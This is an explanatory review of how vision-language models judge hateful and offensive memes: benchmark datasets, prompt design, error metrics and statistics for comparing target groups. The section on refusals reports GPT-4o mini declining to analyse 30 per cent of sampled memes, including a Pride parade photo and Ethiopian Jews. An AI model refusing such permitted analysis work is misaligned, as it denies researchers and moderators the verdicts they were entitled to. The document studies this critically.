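# Bias in vision-language models' judgements of hateful and offensive images and memes

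## Hateful memes, chat models and what counts as bias

A vision-language model takes images and text as input and answers in text. The best-known chat assistants work this way, so anyone can show one a picture and ask whether it is hateful, whom it attacks and why. The reply contains a verdict, which is the model's classification of the item, such as hateful or not hateful. Researchers who audit these models for bias examine whether their verdicts and mistakes depend on things they shouldn't, such as which social group appears in the picture.

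Much of this research uses memes, which are images with a short text laid over them, usually as a joke. Memes are hard to judge because their meaning often depends on the text and image together. Kiela, Firooz and colleagues (2020), in *The Hateful Memes Challenge*, gave the usual illustration. The sentence "Love the way you smell today" and a photograph of a skunk are each harmless, but together they make an insult. That example is mean rather than hateful, but *Is GPT-4o mini Blinded by its Own Safety Filters?* (2025) reproduces a hateful one from the dataset, in which a caption containing the word "blast" runs across a man in traditional attire. With that picture, the reader is led to take "blast" as an explosion, and the meme becomes a racist stereotype. Over a picture of friends dancing at a party, "blast" just means fun, so a model that reads only the caption can't tell the two memes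 apart.

### Hateful, offensive and harmful

Studies ask models about three different properties, and the words are not interchangeable.

Kiela and colleagues define hate speech narrowly, as a direct or indirect attack on people over a protected characteristic: race, ethnicity, caste, religion, nationality, immigration status, sex, gender identity, sexual orientation, disability or disease. An attack can be violent or dehumanising speech, a statement that a group is inferior, a call to exclude or segregate a group, or mockery of a hate crime. Insulting a famous person counts only if the insult targets one of those characteristics. Attacking a terrorist organisation does not count, but equating the organisation with an ethnic group does. Applying the definition therefore takes a fair amount of knowledge about the world.

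*Detecting Harmful Memes and Their Targets* (Pramanick, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2021) uses "harmful" much more broadly than "hateful" or "offensive". The term covers any meme that could hurt an individual, an organisation, a community or society, including through defamation or emotional disturbance. In the paper, offensive memes typically mock or bully someone, and hateful memes are offensive ones that attack a person or group over attributes such as religion or gender. One example likens ABC and CNN to China, implying that the broadcasters practise censorship. It is classed as harmful to the broadcasters but neither hateful nor offensive.

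"Offensive" is the vaguest of the three terms. *Inferring Offensiveness in Images from Natural Language Supervision* (Schramowski and Kersting, 2021) uses wording from a legal glossary that ranges from abusive and indecent to obscene and menacing, so a photograph can be offensive in that sense without attacking anyone.

Kiela and colleagues considered a separate class for offensive content but decided against it, because it would blur the boundary with hate and make the result harder to act on. That choice makes sense for a moderator who must either remove a post or leave it up. But it also means that every nasty joke must be labelled either hateful or not hateful, and models make mistakes on these jokes. In *AHA-Memes* (2026), a benchmark of Arabic memes, the harmless memes that Gemini 2.5 Pro wrongly called hateful were offensive jokes in dialect. If the question had been whether the jokes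 were offensive, the same answers might have counted as correct.

### The datasets

Kiela and colleagues, then at Facebook AI, started from more than a million images that people had posted in public social media groups in the United States. Removing duplicates and images that weren't memes left 162,000. Annotators then discarded non-English memes, memes with content such as nudity or calls to violence, and memes with slurs, since a slur reveals the hate in the text alone. About 46,000 memes remained. Because memes with slurs were removed, the dataset is of little use for studying reclaimed slurs, which members of the insulted group use without hostility. To avoid copyright problems, the annotators rebuilt each meme with a Getty Images stock photograph that preserved its meaning, and dropped the meme if they couldn't find one. Other annotators, after four hours of training on the definition,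 rated the new memes from definitely hateful to definitely not hateful. Experts settled the serious disagreements.

In the last step, the annotators tried to make benign confounders for each hateful meme. These are harmless memes that differ from it only in the image or only in the text. With roses in place of the skunk, the text is a compliment again. With the skunk kept and the text changed to "skunks have a very particular smell", the meme is a plain statement. A model that has only learned to associate a certain word or kind of picture with hate will fail on one of these. The finished dataset has 10,000 memes. *ExPO-HM* (2025) gives 12,000, probably because that figure includes memes from a later competition. In the development and test sets, 40 per cent of the memes are hateful only through the combination of image and text, 10 per cent are hateful in the image or text alone, 40 per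 cent are confounders and 10 per cent are random harmless memes.

A new group of trained annotators agreed with the test's official labels 84.7 per cent of the time. Agreement between the original raters was 68.4 on Cohen's kappa, a scale on which 0 is chance and 100 is complete agreement. The best model that Kiela and colleagues tried, a version of Visual BERT they trained on the dataset, reached 69.5 per cent accuracy. A text-only model reached 62.8 per cent, and image-only models were barely better than chance.

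Kiela and colleagues also counted the words and objects in each category of meme. "White", "black" and "dishwasher" (a sexist term for women) are among the ten most frequent words in memes that are hateful only when text and image are combined. All three are also in the top ten for the harmless memes with a swapped image, so none of them is enough to identify a meme as hateful. The words are less balanced for religion, since "Muslims" is among the most frequent words in memes whose text or image is hateful on its own (nearly always the text) but is not in the top ten for any harmless category. An object detector found people, cars, chairs and dogs among the ten most common objects in every category. The team judged the images fairly evenly balanced, but remarked that the detector itself looked biased.

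The hateful memes attack some groups far more often than others. In the development set, 47.1 per cent of the memes with these annotations attack a race or ethnicity and 39.3 per cent a religion, against 4.9 per cent for sexual orientation and 4.1 per cent for gender identity. That set has about 250 hateful memes, so roughly ten attack gender identity, too few to give a reliable error rate for transgender people.

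MAMI is one of two other datasets that recur in the audits. *SemEval-2022 Task 5* (Fersini, Gasparini and colleagues, 2022) introduced it for a public competition. It has 10,000 training memes and 1,000 test memes, half of them misogynous, with further labels for shaming, stereotype, objectification and violence. Three crowd workers judged each meme, and the majority decided its label. Agreement was only moderate on whether a meme was misogynous (0.58 on Fleiss' kappa, where 1 is complete agreement) and lower on the type of misogyny (0.34).

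HarMeme, from Pramanick and colleagues, contains 3,544 real memes about COVID-19, which annotators graded as harmless, partially harmful or very harmful. They also recorded whether each harmful meme targeted an individual, an organisation, a community or society at large.

### From CLIP to chat models

Before chat models could take images as input, Schramowski and Kersting used CLIP to judge whether images were offensive. OpenAI had trained CLIP on 400 million image-text pairs to match each image with its text. CLIP outputs vectors rather than text, one for each image or sentence. Cosine similarity, the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths, measures how closely they point the same way, and so how well an image and a sentence match. Schramowski and Kersting compared each photograph with two sentences, one saying the image was about something positive and the other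 something negative, and took the closer match as CLIP's judgement.

This crude method did about as well as conventional image classifiers that they had trained for the task. They then left CLIP unchanged and adjusted only the vectors for the two sentences, using photographs that survey participants had rated as moral or immoral. Accuracy rose to 96.3 per cent. This somewhat overstates how well the method works, because they had excluded the 1,267 photographs out of 2,941 that had middling ratings, which are presumably the hardest to classify.

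CLIP had also learned only an approximate notion of offensiveness. When applied to ImageNet, a standard collection of over a million training photographs, the method flagged more than 30,000 images. These included swastikas and degrading pictures of women, but the largest classes were gas masks, guillotines and revolvers, and hundreds of the images showed ticks and spiders. Schramowski and Kersting wanted a person to review whatever the method selected, and they cautioned that it was unclear whether CLIP had built-in social biases.

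Chat models made the procedure much simpler, because researchers could show the model a picture and ask whether it was hateful. *GPT-4V(ision) as A Social Media Analysis Engine* (2023) tested GPT-4V, OpenAI's first widely available chat model with vision, on all 1,000 memes in the Hateful Memes test set, using the ChatGPT website. The prompt told the model that it was an expert system for detecting hate speech and asked for a verdict on four pictures at a time. The test was zero-shot, meaning the prompt included no worked examples. Accuracy was 70.3 per cent, about level with the best model in Kiela and colleagues' tests and 14 points below people. Precision, the share of flagged memes that were hateful, was 87.1 per cent.

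The researchers read the high precision as proficiency in identifying hate, but GPT-4V also missed many hateful memes. *FBHM* (Bhaskar, Rizwan and colleagues, 2026) reports that the test set contained 490 hateful and 510 harmless memes. With those totals, the published accuracy and precision are consistent only if GPT-4V flagged about 260 memes, some 226 of them correctly. It therefore missed more than half of the hateful memes while wrongly flagging about 7 per cent of the harmless ones. The accuracy figure alone does not show this caution. The researchers also noticed that GPT-4V tended to have memorised benchmark material, so even 70.3 per cent may be too high.

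Later models show the same caution on Arabic memes. In the zero-shot tests in *AHA-Memes*, the models' main failure was low recall, meaning that they missed many of the hateful memes. In *Small Cues, Big Consequences*, Sharma and Patil (2026) ran four leading models on HarMeme's 354 test memes. Claude Opus 4.6 got 78.8 per cent right, GPT-5.5 69.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro 68.4 and Kimi K2.6 61.8. Some of the errors may come from HarMeme's definition, which counts a meme as harmful if it damages a politician's public image. A chat model could reasonably label a joke about Donald Trump harmless.

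### Counting errors group by group

Comparing groups requires counting false positives and false negatives separately. The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that the model flags, and the false negative rate is the share of hateful items that it misses. Both definitions assume for now that the reference label, the human classification that researchers score a verdict against, is correct. In an invented example, a model judges 200 memes for each of three target groups, which are the groups that the memes attack or mention.

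| Target group | Hateful memes: flagged / missed | Harmless memes: flagged / passed | Share of all memes flagged | False negative rate | False positive rate | Macro-F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 80 / 20 | 10 / 90 | 45% | 20% | 10% | 0.85 |
| B | 32 / 8 | 16 / 144 | 24% | 20% | 10% | 0.83 |
| C | 26 / 14 | 64 / 96 | 45% | 35% | 40% | 0.56 |

Macro-F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores for each class, here hateful and harmless. A class's F1 score combines precision and recall. It is twice the number of correct verdicts for that class, divided by the same doubled number plus all the mistakes. For group A, the hateful class scores 160 / (160 + 10 + 20), or 0.84, and the harmless class scores 180 / (180 + 20 + 10), or 0.86, so macro-F1 is 0.85. Each class counts equally however common it is, so a model can't score well by calling everything harmless in a set with little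 hate. Fersini and colleagues ranked the MAMI entries by macro-F1, and the winning system scored 0.834.

The model flags memes about group A almost twice as often as memes about group B because the sample contains more hateful memes about A. Its error rates are identical for the two groups, so the difference in flagging is not evidence of bias. The model flags the same share of memes about A and C, but here it is biased, because a harmless meme about C is four times as likely to be flagged as one about A. Macro-F1 also differs between A and B despite the equal error rates, because the score depends on the proportion of hateful memes. A small gap in macro-F1 between groups can therefore come from the sample alone.

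### Four things called bias

Most people who call a moderation model biased mean that its error rates differ by target group, as with A and C. Misses leave attacks on a group online, while false alarms silence harmless talk about it, often by its own members. The MAMI competition, whose entrants were trained classifiers and not chat models, shows how false alarms arise. At least three quarters of the 65 teams wrongly flagged the same 109 harmless memes out of 500. Of those 109, 38 per cent contained words or phrases common in sexist jokes, such as "kitchen" or "dishwasher", and some of the others were feminist memes.

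A model's verdict on the same meme can also change with the name or face of the person shown as having posted it. Some of this dependence is legitimate, because a slur from a hostile stranger is a different act from the same slur used by a member of the group it targets, and a phrase that looks offensive may be satire or a quotation. An auditor has to decide in advance which differences between posters should affect the verdict.

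The word "bias" can also mean that a model agrees more closely with some people or cultures than with others. This makes the reference label itself questionable, because a majority vote hides disagreement among annotators and depends on who they are. HarMeme's annotators were 15 linguists and language-technology researchers aged 24 to 45, ten of them men, so high accuracy on HarMeme means agreement with that group.

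Finally, a model may describe groups differently even when it gives them the same verdict. For example, it could judge photographs of two men harmless but call one man "intimidating" and the other "confident". CLIP could not show this kind of bias because it produced no prose. When the researchers asked GPT-4V an open question about each meme, it answered with a paragraph. In one case, it explained that "fruit" can be a slur for a gay man and "vegetable" an insult to disabled people. These paragraphs have no reference labels, so researchers have to study the wording.

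With all four, a difference between groups needs further investigation. Kiela and colleagues found that memes attack different groups in different ways, such as comparing them to criminals or mocking a disability, and some of these attacks are easier to recognise than others. If a model misses more hate against one group, the cause may be the group or the style of attack, and Bhaskar and colleagues point out that ordinary datasets can't separate the two. Controlled identity swaps, which change only the group and keep the rest of the meme the same, solve much of that problem.

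Someone still has to judge what the right answer is. Sharma and Patil's dataset includes a picture of an elderly woman with the caption "you can hide but you can't run", labelled hateful because it taunts her for her age. If a young woman replaces her, the taunt disappears and the label flips. The Hateful Memes Challenge doesn't list age in its definition, so the original might not count as hateful under that definition unless the taunt is about disability. A model that gave both versions the same verdict would be consistent, but by Sharma and Patil's labels it would be wrong about one of them.

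## Asking a model for a verdict

A model can give the same meme different verdicts when the prompt changes, so an auditor has to choose the prompt's wording and the answer format before comparing groups.

### What to put in the prompt

The simplest prompt is a direct question. Van and Wu (2025), in *Detecting and Mitigating Hateful Content in Multimodal Memes with Vision-Language Models*, asked OpenAI's GPT-4o "Is this meme hateful?" about a picture of a couple dancing, with a caption about converting a dishwasher into a weed eater. GPT-4o described the picture correctly but missed the sexist use of "dishwasher" and called the meme lighthearted and silly.

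Van and Wu's solution was a "definition-guided" prompt. It contains a version of Kiela and colleagues' definition of hate speech and a rule for applying it: a meme is hateful if its image or text is hateful alone, or if the two are harmless alone but hateful together. The model must write a short explanation, then a label, then the probability that the meme is hateful. Including the definition makes sense in an audit, because the model and the annotators should apply the same standard. But the prompt's definition has to match the annotators' closely. Van and Wu's version also counts "evoking pain from historical figures" as hateful, which could lead the model to label a harmless joke about Hitler as hateful.

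With this prompt, GPT-4o classified 75.5 per cent of the Hateful Memes test set correctly, against 70.3 per cent for GPT-4V in the 2023 study. It's hard to know how much the definition contributed, because the published scores for simple prompts that Van and Wu used for comparison came from older models, Flamingo and OpenFlamingo.

Rizwan, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Limits of Zero Shot Vision Language Models*, varied the prompt more systematically. Their early preprint, *Zero shot VLMs for hate meme detection* (2024), covers five open models from 2023: IDEFICS, two sizes of LLaVA-1.5 and two versions of InstructBLIP. The basic prompt named the two possible labels. Other versions added the dataset's definitions, a transcript of the meme's text, or both. With each of these four versions, the researchers asked for either a label alone or a label with an explanation of up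 to 30 words, which made eight prompts in all.

They used 500 Hateful Memes items, the MAMI test set, HarMeme's test set and a similar set of memes about US politics. Rizwan and colleagues' code for the published version also includes Bangla and Hinglish memes. The preprint gives these accuracies for the larger LLaVA-1.5 model, which has 13 billion parameters:

| Added to the basic prompt | Hateful Memes: label only | Hateful Memes: with explanation | MAMI: label only | MAMI: with explanation |
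| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 53.0% | 53.8% | 60.7% | 60.3% |
| Definition | 59.1% | 51.0% | 60.1% | 59.7% |
| Transcript | 56.4% | 54.9% | 54.7% | 60.6% |
| Definition and transcript | 57.6% | 52.5% | 65.0% | 63.3% |

The definition helped on Hateful Memes when the model gave only a label, but made little difference on MAMI. On the political memes, it lowered accuracy from 56.9 to 48.2 per cent. With 500 memes, each score has a margin of error of about four points either way, so some smaller differences are probably noise. None of the models did well on Hateful Memes with any prompt, as the best result was 60.8 per cent and guessing would give 50.

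Some models also failed the task completely, which their accuracy alone doesn't show. One InstructBLIP model, given the definitions, got 65.0 per cent accuracy on HarMeme but a macro-F1 of only 39.4, exactly the scores it would get by calling all 354 memes harmless.

Yamagishi (2024), in *YYama @ Multimodal Hate Speech Event Detection 2024*, found that simple prompts beat detailed ones in a related zero-shot task. An auditor should therefore try several reasonable prompts and check whether a difference between groups appears with all of them. If the memes or the annotators come from different backgrounds, the auditor should also vary the language of the prompt and any persona prompt, and check whether the difference remains.

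The choice of labels matters too. *Beyond Hate* (2026) tested GPT-5.1 and two open models with a prompt that offered "Hateful" or "Neutral". A nasty joke that attacks no protected group is neither, so the right answer depends on which label the researchers intended for such cases. The labels "Hateful" and "Not hateful" would at least cover every case.

A sample answer in the prompt can influence the verdict. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chowdhury, Hasan and colleagues (2026) tested four older models, including GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku, on 250 hateful and 250 harmless memes. Their zero-shot prompt included one sample answer to show the format, and its label was "non-hateful", which could easily push a model towards harmless verdicts. Rizwan and colleagues' prompts showed a sample output for each label, which is less likely to favour one of them.

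Worked examples have a stronger effect, whether helpful or harmful. When Chowdhury and colleagues added three labelled memes to the prompt, LLaVA-7B changed its verdict on a Holocaust joke from hateful to non-hateful. In the answers they reproduce, the model first identified Nazi soldiers in the photograph, but after the examples it described only an old black-and-white photo of people. The researchers attribute the change to the examples, none of which contained similar imagery, but this is a single meme.

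Van and Wu got better results by choosing examples that resembled each test meme. They used CLIP to find the closest images and balanced the two labels. Accuracy for Google's Gemini Pro Vision rose from 66.1 per cent with no examples to 71.8 with four and 72.9 with eight. But this method is less suited to comparing groups, because the Hateful Memes data contains many attacks on race and few on gender identity, so a meme about race would usually get more relevant examples.

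### Labels, explanations and probabilities

A one-word label is easy to collect and score. Asking for an explanation as well may improve the verdict, but only if the model writes the explanation first. Chat models generate text in order, so an explanation written after the label can't have influenced it. Chowdhury and colleagues asked for the label first, while Van and Wu asked for the explanation first.

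Asking a model to reason does not reliably improve its verdicts. In the table above, asking for an explanation lowered LLaVA's accuracy on Hateful Memes with three of the four prompts. Yang, Wang and Zhang (2026) argue in *EVL-MCoT* that a single chain of reasoning covers too few angles on a meme, and propose combining several. Explanations are still useful for finding correct labels given for bad reasons. For example, GPT-4o mini correctly flagged a racist meme in Chowdhury and colleagues' test, but its explanation cited a harmless phrase from the meme template and ignored the line about a shooting range.

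Unlike a label, a probability could show how close a verdict was. It also lets the auditor move the threshold for calling a meme hateful and see whether a difference between groups persists. The usual summary of such scores is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen hateful meme gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting as half. Random guessing would give an AUROC of about 50 per cent.

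GPT-4o's probabilities added very little to its labels. Its AUROC on the test set was 74.2 per cent, slightly below its accuracy of 75.5 per cent. The set had almost equal numbers of hateful and harmless memes, so a model that gave only labels would have an AUROC about equal to its accuracy. Gemini Pro Vision's probabilities added more, with an AUROC of 70.0 per cent against an accuracy of 66.1 per cent.

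The difference is clearer on a second test set of 2,000 memes. GPT-4o's accuracy was 76.9 per cent, just above the 76.5 per cent of the most accurate competition winner that Van and Wu list. But GPT-4o was worse at ranking memes by how likely they were to be hateful, with an AUROC of 76.3 against 84.5 for the best winner, a system trained on the dataset.

Two of Van and Wu's examples show why a model's confident probability should be treated with caution. One meme has the word "overdose" over slices of watermelon. GPT-4o interpreted it as a joke about eating too much watermelon and classified it as non-hateful, with a probability of 0.01. Van and Wu present this as a successful detection, which implies that the reference label is non-hateful. Their earlier paper, *Detecting and Correcting Hate Speech in Multimodal Memes* (2023), describes another model that also classified an "overdose" meme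 about food as non-hateful.

However, watermelon is also an old racist stereotype about Black Americans. GPT-4o's explanation doesn't mention it, so the correct label isn't evidence that the model considered the stereotype and ruled it out. In the other example, a person makes a positive gesture beside the words "i'm down.. with that". The reference label is hateful, presumably because the caption is a pun on Down's syndrome, but GPT-4o gave a probability of 0.0. It was as confident in this wrong answer as in its correct answer on the watermelon meme.

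Researchers also need to know what the confidence score refers to. *Is GPT-4o mini Blinded by its Own Safety Filters?* asked the model for its confidence in the final classification. A score of 95 per cent for "not hateful" therefore means a 5 per cent probability of hate, and an auditor has to convert it before calculating AUROC.

### Transcripts and repeated runs

Researchers often type out the text in a meme and send it with the image. This helps models that read small or distorted lettering badly, and it lets an auditor separate reading mistakes from mistakes of judgement. In Van and Wu's tests, adding a transcript raised Gemini Pro Vision's accuracy by 1.2 points on the first test set and 0.7 on the second. GPT-4o's accuracy fell slightly on the first set and by four points on the second, from 76.9 to 72.9 per cent. Van and Wu do not settle on a reason. The image alone is also closer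 to what a user would send, which is another reason to leave out the transcript when testing a model that reads well.

Verdicts can vary even when the prompt and image stay the same. Most chat models have a temperature setting, which controls how random their output is. Rizwan and colleagues set it to 1.0 for the larger LLaVA model because lower values gave worse results. They also ran IDEFICS at two levels of compression, which saves memory by storing the model's numbers less precisely. With the transcript prompt, IDEFICS's accuracy on Hateful Memes was 53.0 per cent at 4 bits and 58.0 per cent at 8 bits. An audit may therefore be hard to repeat if it reports only the model's name and not these settings.

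Van and Wu (2023) ran each meme five times and took the majority verdict to reduce the effect of randomness. This makes the final label more stable but can exaggerate a difference between groups. Suppose a model flags each meme about one group in 60 per cent of runs and each meme about another in 40 per cent. If the runs are independent, a majority vote of five will flag about 68 per cent of the first group's memes and 32 per cent of the second's, widening the gap from 20 points to about 36. Publishing the share of runs that flagged each meme avoids this problem.

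### Which part of the image matters

A later preprint by Rizwan and colleagues, *Exploring the Limits of Zero Shot Vision Language Models* (2024), looks at what causes wrong verdicts. The researchers ranked every combination of model and prompt by its average macro-F1, giving larger datasets more weight. The best combination was the larger LLaVA-1.5 model with a prompt that included a definition and transcript and asked only for a label. They then examined 799 memes that this combination got wrong.

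The researchers used an algorithm called SLIC to divide each meme into 5 to 12 superpixels, or patches of similar neighbouring pixels. They covered the area around one patch at a time in white and asked the model again. If the verdict became correct, they treated the covered area as a cause of the mistake.

Many false alarms on Hateful Memes disappeared this way. Most were memes made of two stacked pictures, often with a person and an ape or goat in the same frame. On MAMI, the causes included distorted faces of women and words such as "girlfriend". Some misses also disappeared when the researchers covered part of a cluttered picture.

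Other mistakes remained whichever part of the picture the researchers covered. The hateful memes still missed in Hateful Memes and MAMI were largely implicit, such as "sandwich maker" over a photograph of a cheerful woman. Covering part of the picture can't show the model the connection it missed between the words and the image. Many of the remaining false alarms looked hateful to the researchers, who concluded that the reference labels were wrong. They may be right, but they inspected only memes where the model disagreed with the label. Some of the memes the model was counted as getting right may also have wrong labels, and correcting those would lower its score.

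The researchers also grouped the mistakes automatically, using CLIP's vectors for the images and text. The groups matched much of the manual analysis for Hateful Memes and MAMI, including a cluster of false alarms around the word "gorilla". The match was weaker for the misses on the COVID-19 and political memes.

In the covering test, a random change of verdict can look like an effect of covering part of the meme. If a model changes its verdict at random in 10 per cent of runs, there is a 57 per cent chance of at least one such change across eight covered versions. Running the original meme eight times would show how many changes to expect without covering anything. A word covered in the picture may also remain in the transcript in the prompt, where the model can still read it.

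### Refusals

Sometimes the model or its provider's filter declines to judge a meme. These refusals affect users and may be more common for some groups, so they are worth counting rather than dropping as missing data.

*Is GPT-4o mini Blinded by its Own Safety Filters?* reports a test using a sample of 500 memes from the Hateful Memes training set, of which 487 remained after loading and parsing failures. GPT-4o mini refused 144 of these, or 30 per cent. The researchers then sent the 144 images again without the separate text and asked for a neutral analysis. The model refused 72 again, so they attributed those refusals to the image. It accepted the other 72, so they attributed the original refusals of those memes to the text. They concluded that separate image and text filters were blocking memes before the model could process the two together.

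This is weaker evidence than the neat split suggests. The researchers did not test the text alone, so they would have attributed a refusal to the text even if only the combination of text and image triggered it. The second request also dropped the question about hate, which may have made a refusal less likely. Unless the researchers removed the text printed on each meme, the test meant to use only the image still included the words.

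GPT-4o mini declined to process an image of Adolf Hitler, but also a common Leonardo DiCaprio meme, a picture of a Pride parade and a photograph of Ethiopian Jews. The last two refusals look worrying because they suggest that the model might refuse images of some groups more often than others. The researchers would need refusal rates for comparable images of other groups to establish that.

The study's main results table is also misleading. It is titled "Excluding Refusals", but it includes all 487 memes, and an appendix explains that the researchers counted every refusal as a verdict of hateful. The table therefore shows 217 flagged memes, although GPT-4o mini called only 73 hateful. The published counts give a false positive rate of 29 per cent. For the memes the model judged, the rate could be from 0 to 22 per cent, because the table does not show how many refusals involved harmless memes.

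Leaving refusals out of the error rates can hide a large difference between groups. In an invented example, a model is given 100 hateful and 100 harmless memes about each of two groups, D and E. It judges every meme about D, missing 20 hateful ones and wrongly flagging 10 harmless ones. For E, it refuses to judge 30 hateful and 40 harmless memes. Among the rest, it misses 14 of 70 hateful memes and wrongly flags 6 of 60 harmless ones. With refusals left out, the model misses 20% of hateful memes and wrongly flags 10% of harmless ones for both groups.

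| How the auditor treats refusals | D: false negative rate | D: false positive rate | E: false negative rate | E: false positive rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Drops them | 20% | 10% | 20% | 10% |
| Counts them as hateful | 20% | 10% | 14% | 46% |
| Counts them as harmless | 20% | 10% | 44% | 6% |

When refusals are excluded from the scoring, the model seems to treat the groups identically. If a platform removes every meme the model refuses to judge, it will remove almost half of the harmless memes about E. If it leaves those memes up, it will miss more than twice as much hate against E as against D. An auditor should report each group's refusal rate separately for hateful and harmless memes, then score the model according to how a platform would use it.

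Unusable answers cause the same problem. The later preprint by Rizwan and colleagues excluded a prompt from the ranking if the model gave usable answers for fewer than 90 per cent of the memes. A prompt could therefore stay in the ranking even if up to a tenth of the memes had no usable answer.

### Moderation services and newer models

Companies also sell or give away moderation services, which return scores for fixed categories instead of a written answer. Not all of them check images for hate. According to OpenAI's moderation guide, the company's moderation model accepts images but checks only text for hate, and an image sent alone automatically gets a hate score of 0. An auditor who uploaded only images would find no difference in hate scores between groups, because the service had not checked any of the images for hate.

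Microsoft's Azure service rates hate in images, both alone and combined with text. *Harm categories* describes a severity scale from 0 to 7 for text and for images with text, while images alone get 0, 2, 4 or 6. One example combines a joke about someone repeatedly friending and unfriending the writer with a photograph of a person with Parkinson's. Microsoft rates it medium because it mocks a disability. The earlier *Multimodal API Private Preview Documentation* describes an option to read up to 1,000 characters of text from the image and judge them together with the picture.

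Severity is not the same as hatefulness. Microsoft's low category includes stereotypes but also positive portrayals of groups, and one of its image examples is the "No Hate Speech" movement. An auditor who treated every score above 0 as a verdict of hateful would therefore label campaigns against hate as hateful. Counting only scores of medium or higher would avoid that mistake, but would not flag a meme that Microsoft rates low for implying that Asian people are good at maths.

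Less detail is available about newer chat models. *Yuvion VL* (June 2026), by researchers at Alibaba, introduced a family of content moderation models and reported that the 32-billion-parameter version beat leading commercial models, including GPT-5.4, by an average of 6.7 points on safety tasks. Those tasks range from hate speech to fraud and gambling, and the headline results give no error rates by target group. A model could improve on that average while getting worse at recognising hate against a particular group. To rule that out, a system card, the safety report that a company publishes with a new model, would need to give misses, false alarms and refusals for each group.

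## Comparing error rates across target groups and topics

The simplest way to audit a model is to calculate its false positive and false negative rates for each target group and compare them. Suppose a model flags 10 of 100 harmless memes about one group and 4 of 100 about another. The false positive rate is two and a half times as high for the first group, but with samples this small, the difference could easily be due to chance rather than bias.

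### How large a gap has to be

The gap is 6 percentage points, with a standard error of 3.6 points. The standard error is the square root of p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂, where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of memes. A 95 per cent confidence interval extends about two standard errors each way, so the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from −1 to 13 points. At the same rates, an auditor would need about 550 harmless memes per group to cut the margin of error from 7 points to 3.

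False negative rates are often even less certain. If a model missed three of the roughly ten memes that attack gender identity in the Hateful Memes development set, its true miss rate for such memes could be anywhere from 11 to 60 per cent.

Comparing many groups also produces false positives. Ten groups make 45 pairs, and on average about two of those pairs will show a statistically significant difference at the 95 per cent level even if the model treats every group identically. An auditor who tests all 45 will find at least one such difference more often than not. Choosing the comparisons in advance, or setting a stricter threshold, guards against this.

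Testing the same memes for both groups gives a more precise answer. Suppose the 100 memes in the first example are the same 100 jokes, made once about each group, and the 4 jokes flagged for the second group are among the 10 flagged for the first. The verdict then changes on six jokes, always in the same direction. If the model treated the groups alike, six changes would all go the same way only about 3 per cent of the time. The interval for the gap also narrows to between 1 and 11 points. If the flagged jokes don't overlap at all, the verdict changes on 14 jokes, ten one way and four the other, which is much weaker evidence of a difference. The error rates are 10 and 4 per cent in both cases, so an auditor should also publish how many verdicts changed in each direction.

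### When groups attract different kinds of hate

A larger sample doesn't help if memes attack different groups in different ways. In this invented example, a model misses 10 per cent of open attacks and 50 per cent of implied ones, whoever the target is:

| Target group | Open attacks missed | Implied attacks missed | All hateful memes missed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| F | 8 of 80 | 10 of 20 | 18% |
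| G | 2 of 20 | 40 of 80 | 42% |

The 24-point gap is real, and group G is less protected. But the model is not responding to the group itself, so making it more sensitive to G's name would be the wrong fix.

Real datasets have this kind of imbalance. In *SAFE-MEME*, Nandi, Sharma and Chakraborty (2024) collected 3,343 memes and labelled each as explicit hate, implicit hate or benign. Hate against Black people, Jews and women was often implicit, while hate against Muslims was more explicit.

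Imbalances in training data can bias a model's judgements. Nandi and colleagues trained a small classifier, SAFE-MEME-H, which mislabelled an openly violent meme about Black people as implicit hate and flagged a harmless tribute to Anne Frank as hateful. The researchers attribute both mistakes to the training data, where implicit hate was more common for Black people and Anne Frank often appeared in hateful memes.

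Their third example is less convincing. The caption welcomes a Muslim's death on the grounds that it means one fewer bomber. The reference label is implicit hate, while the classifier's label was explicit hate, which seems at least as reasonable.

The way the researchers collected the memes probably contributed. They found many of the hateful memes by searching for terms such as "Islamophobic Memes" and "Holocaust Trivialization Memes", and the harmless ones by searching for terms such as "funny memes" and "viral memes". Religious groups and the Holocaust would therefore appear mostly in the hateful memes, so a classifier could do well by treating the subject as a sign of hate.

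There is some evidence of this in T5-large, a text-only model that they trained on the same data. They tested it on a second set of memes, which pairs each picture with an explicitly hateful, an implicitly hateful and a harmless caption. About 95.8 per cent of the harmless captions that T5-large mistook for implicit hate contained a group name or hate-related keyword. That figure needs to be compared with how often such words appear in the harmless captions that the model judged correctly, because 64 per cent of all the test items contain a group name or an explicitly hateful expression.

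The same study tested GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 without any training on these memes. On the main test set, GPT-4o flagged 33 per cent of the harmless memes as some kind of hate, and Gemini flagged 29 per cent. Both also overused the implicit label. Fewer than a third of the memes they labelled implicit hate had that reference label. Some of the others were explicit hate, so part of this confusion would disappear if the models only had to judge whether a meme is hateful. These rates combine all target groups, so they don't show which groups the false alarms affected most.

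### One meme, ten groups

FBHM, a benchmark that Bhaskar and colleagues released in May 2026, is designed to separate the effect of the target group from that of the kind of attack. The researchers made 500 base memes using 25 rhetorical forms, including sarcasm, disguised slurs and visual metaphors. They then made a version of each base meme for each of ten target groups: Muslims, Jews, Black people, White people, women, men, transgender people, gay people, immigrants and disabled people. With the resulting 5,000 memes, an auditor can vary either the group or the form while holding the other fixed.

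Some of the forms are deliberately harmless, including ironic praise and counterspeech, which mentions hate to oppose it. The researchers set aside 50 base memes to develop a method for correcting the models, which left 4,500 test memes, 3,000 hateful and 1,500 harmless. Their prompt included a definition of hate speech and a transcript of the meme's text.

The table gives their zero-shot results. The last two columns are calculated from the paper's accuracy and macro-F1 figures and the numbers of hateful and harmless memes, and do not appear in the paper.

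| Model | Hateful Memes: macro-F1 | MAMI: macro-F1 | FBHM: macro-F1 | FBHM: accuracy | FBHM: hateful memes flagged | FBHM: harmless memes flagged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5-mini | 73.6 | 84.8 | 50.2 | 58.4% | 74% | 73% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 70.0 | 81.8 | 52.4 | 56.6% | 65% | 60% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 68.3 | 78.6 | 46.0 | 54.8% | 71% | 78% |
| InternVL-3.5-8B | 64.9 | 74.1 | 46.8 | 56.7% | 75% | 80% |
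| Pixtral-12B | 58.7 | 63.8 | 41.5 | 65.4% | 97% | 98% |
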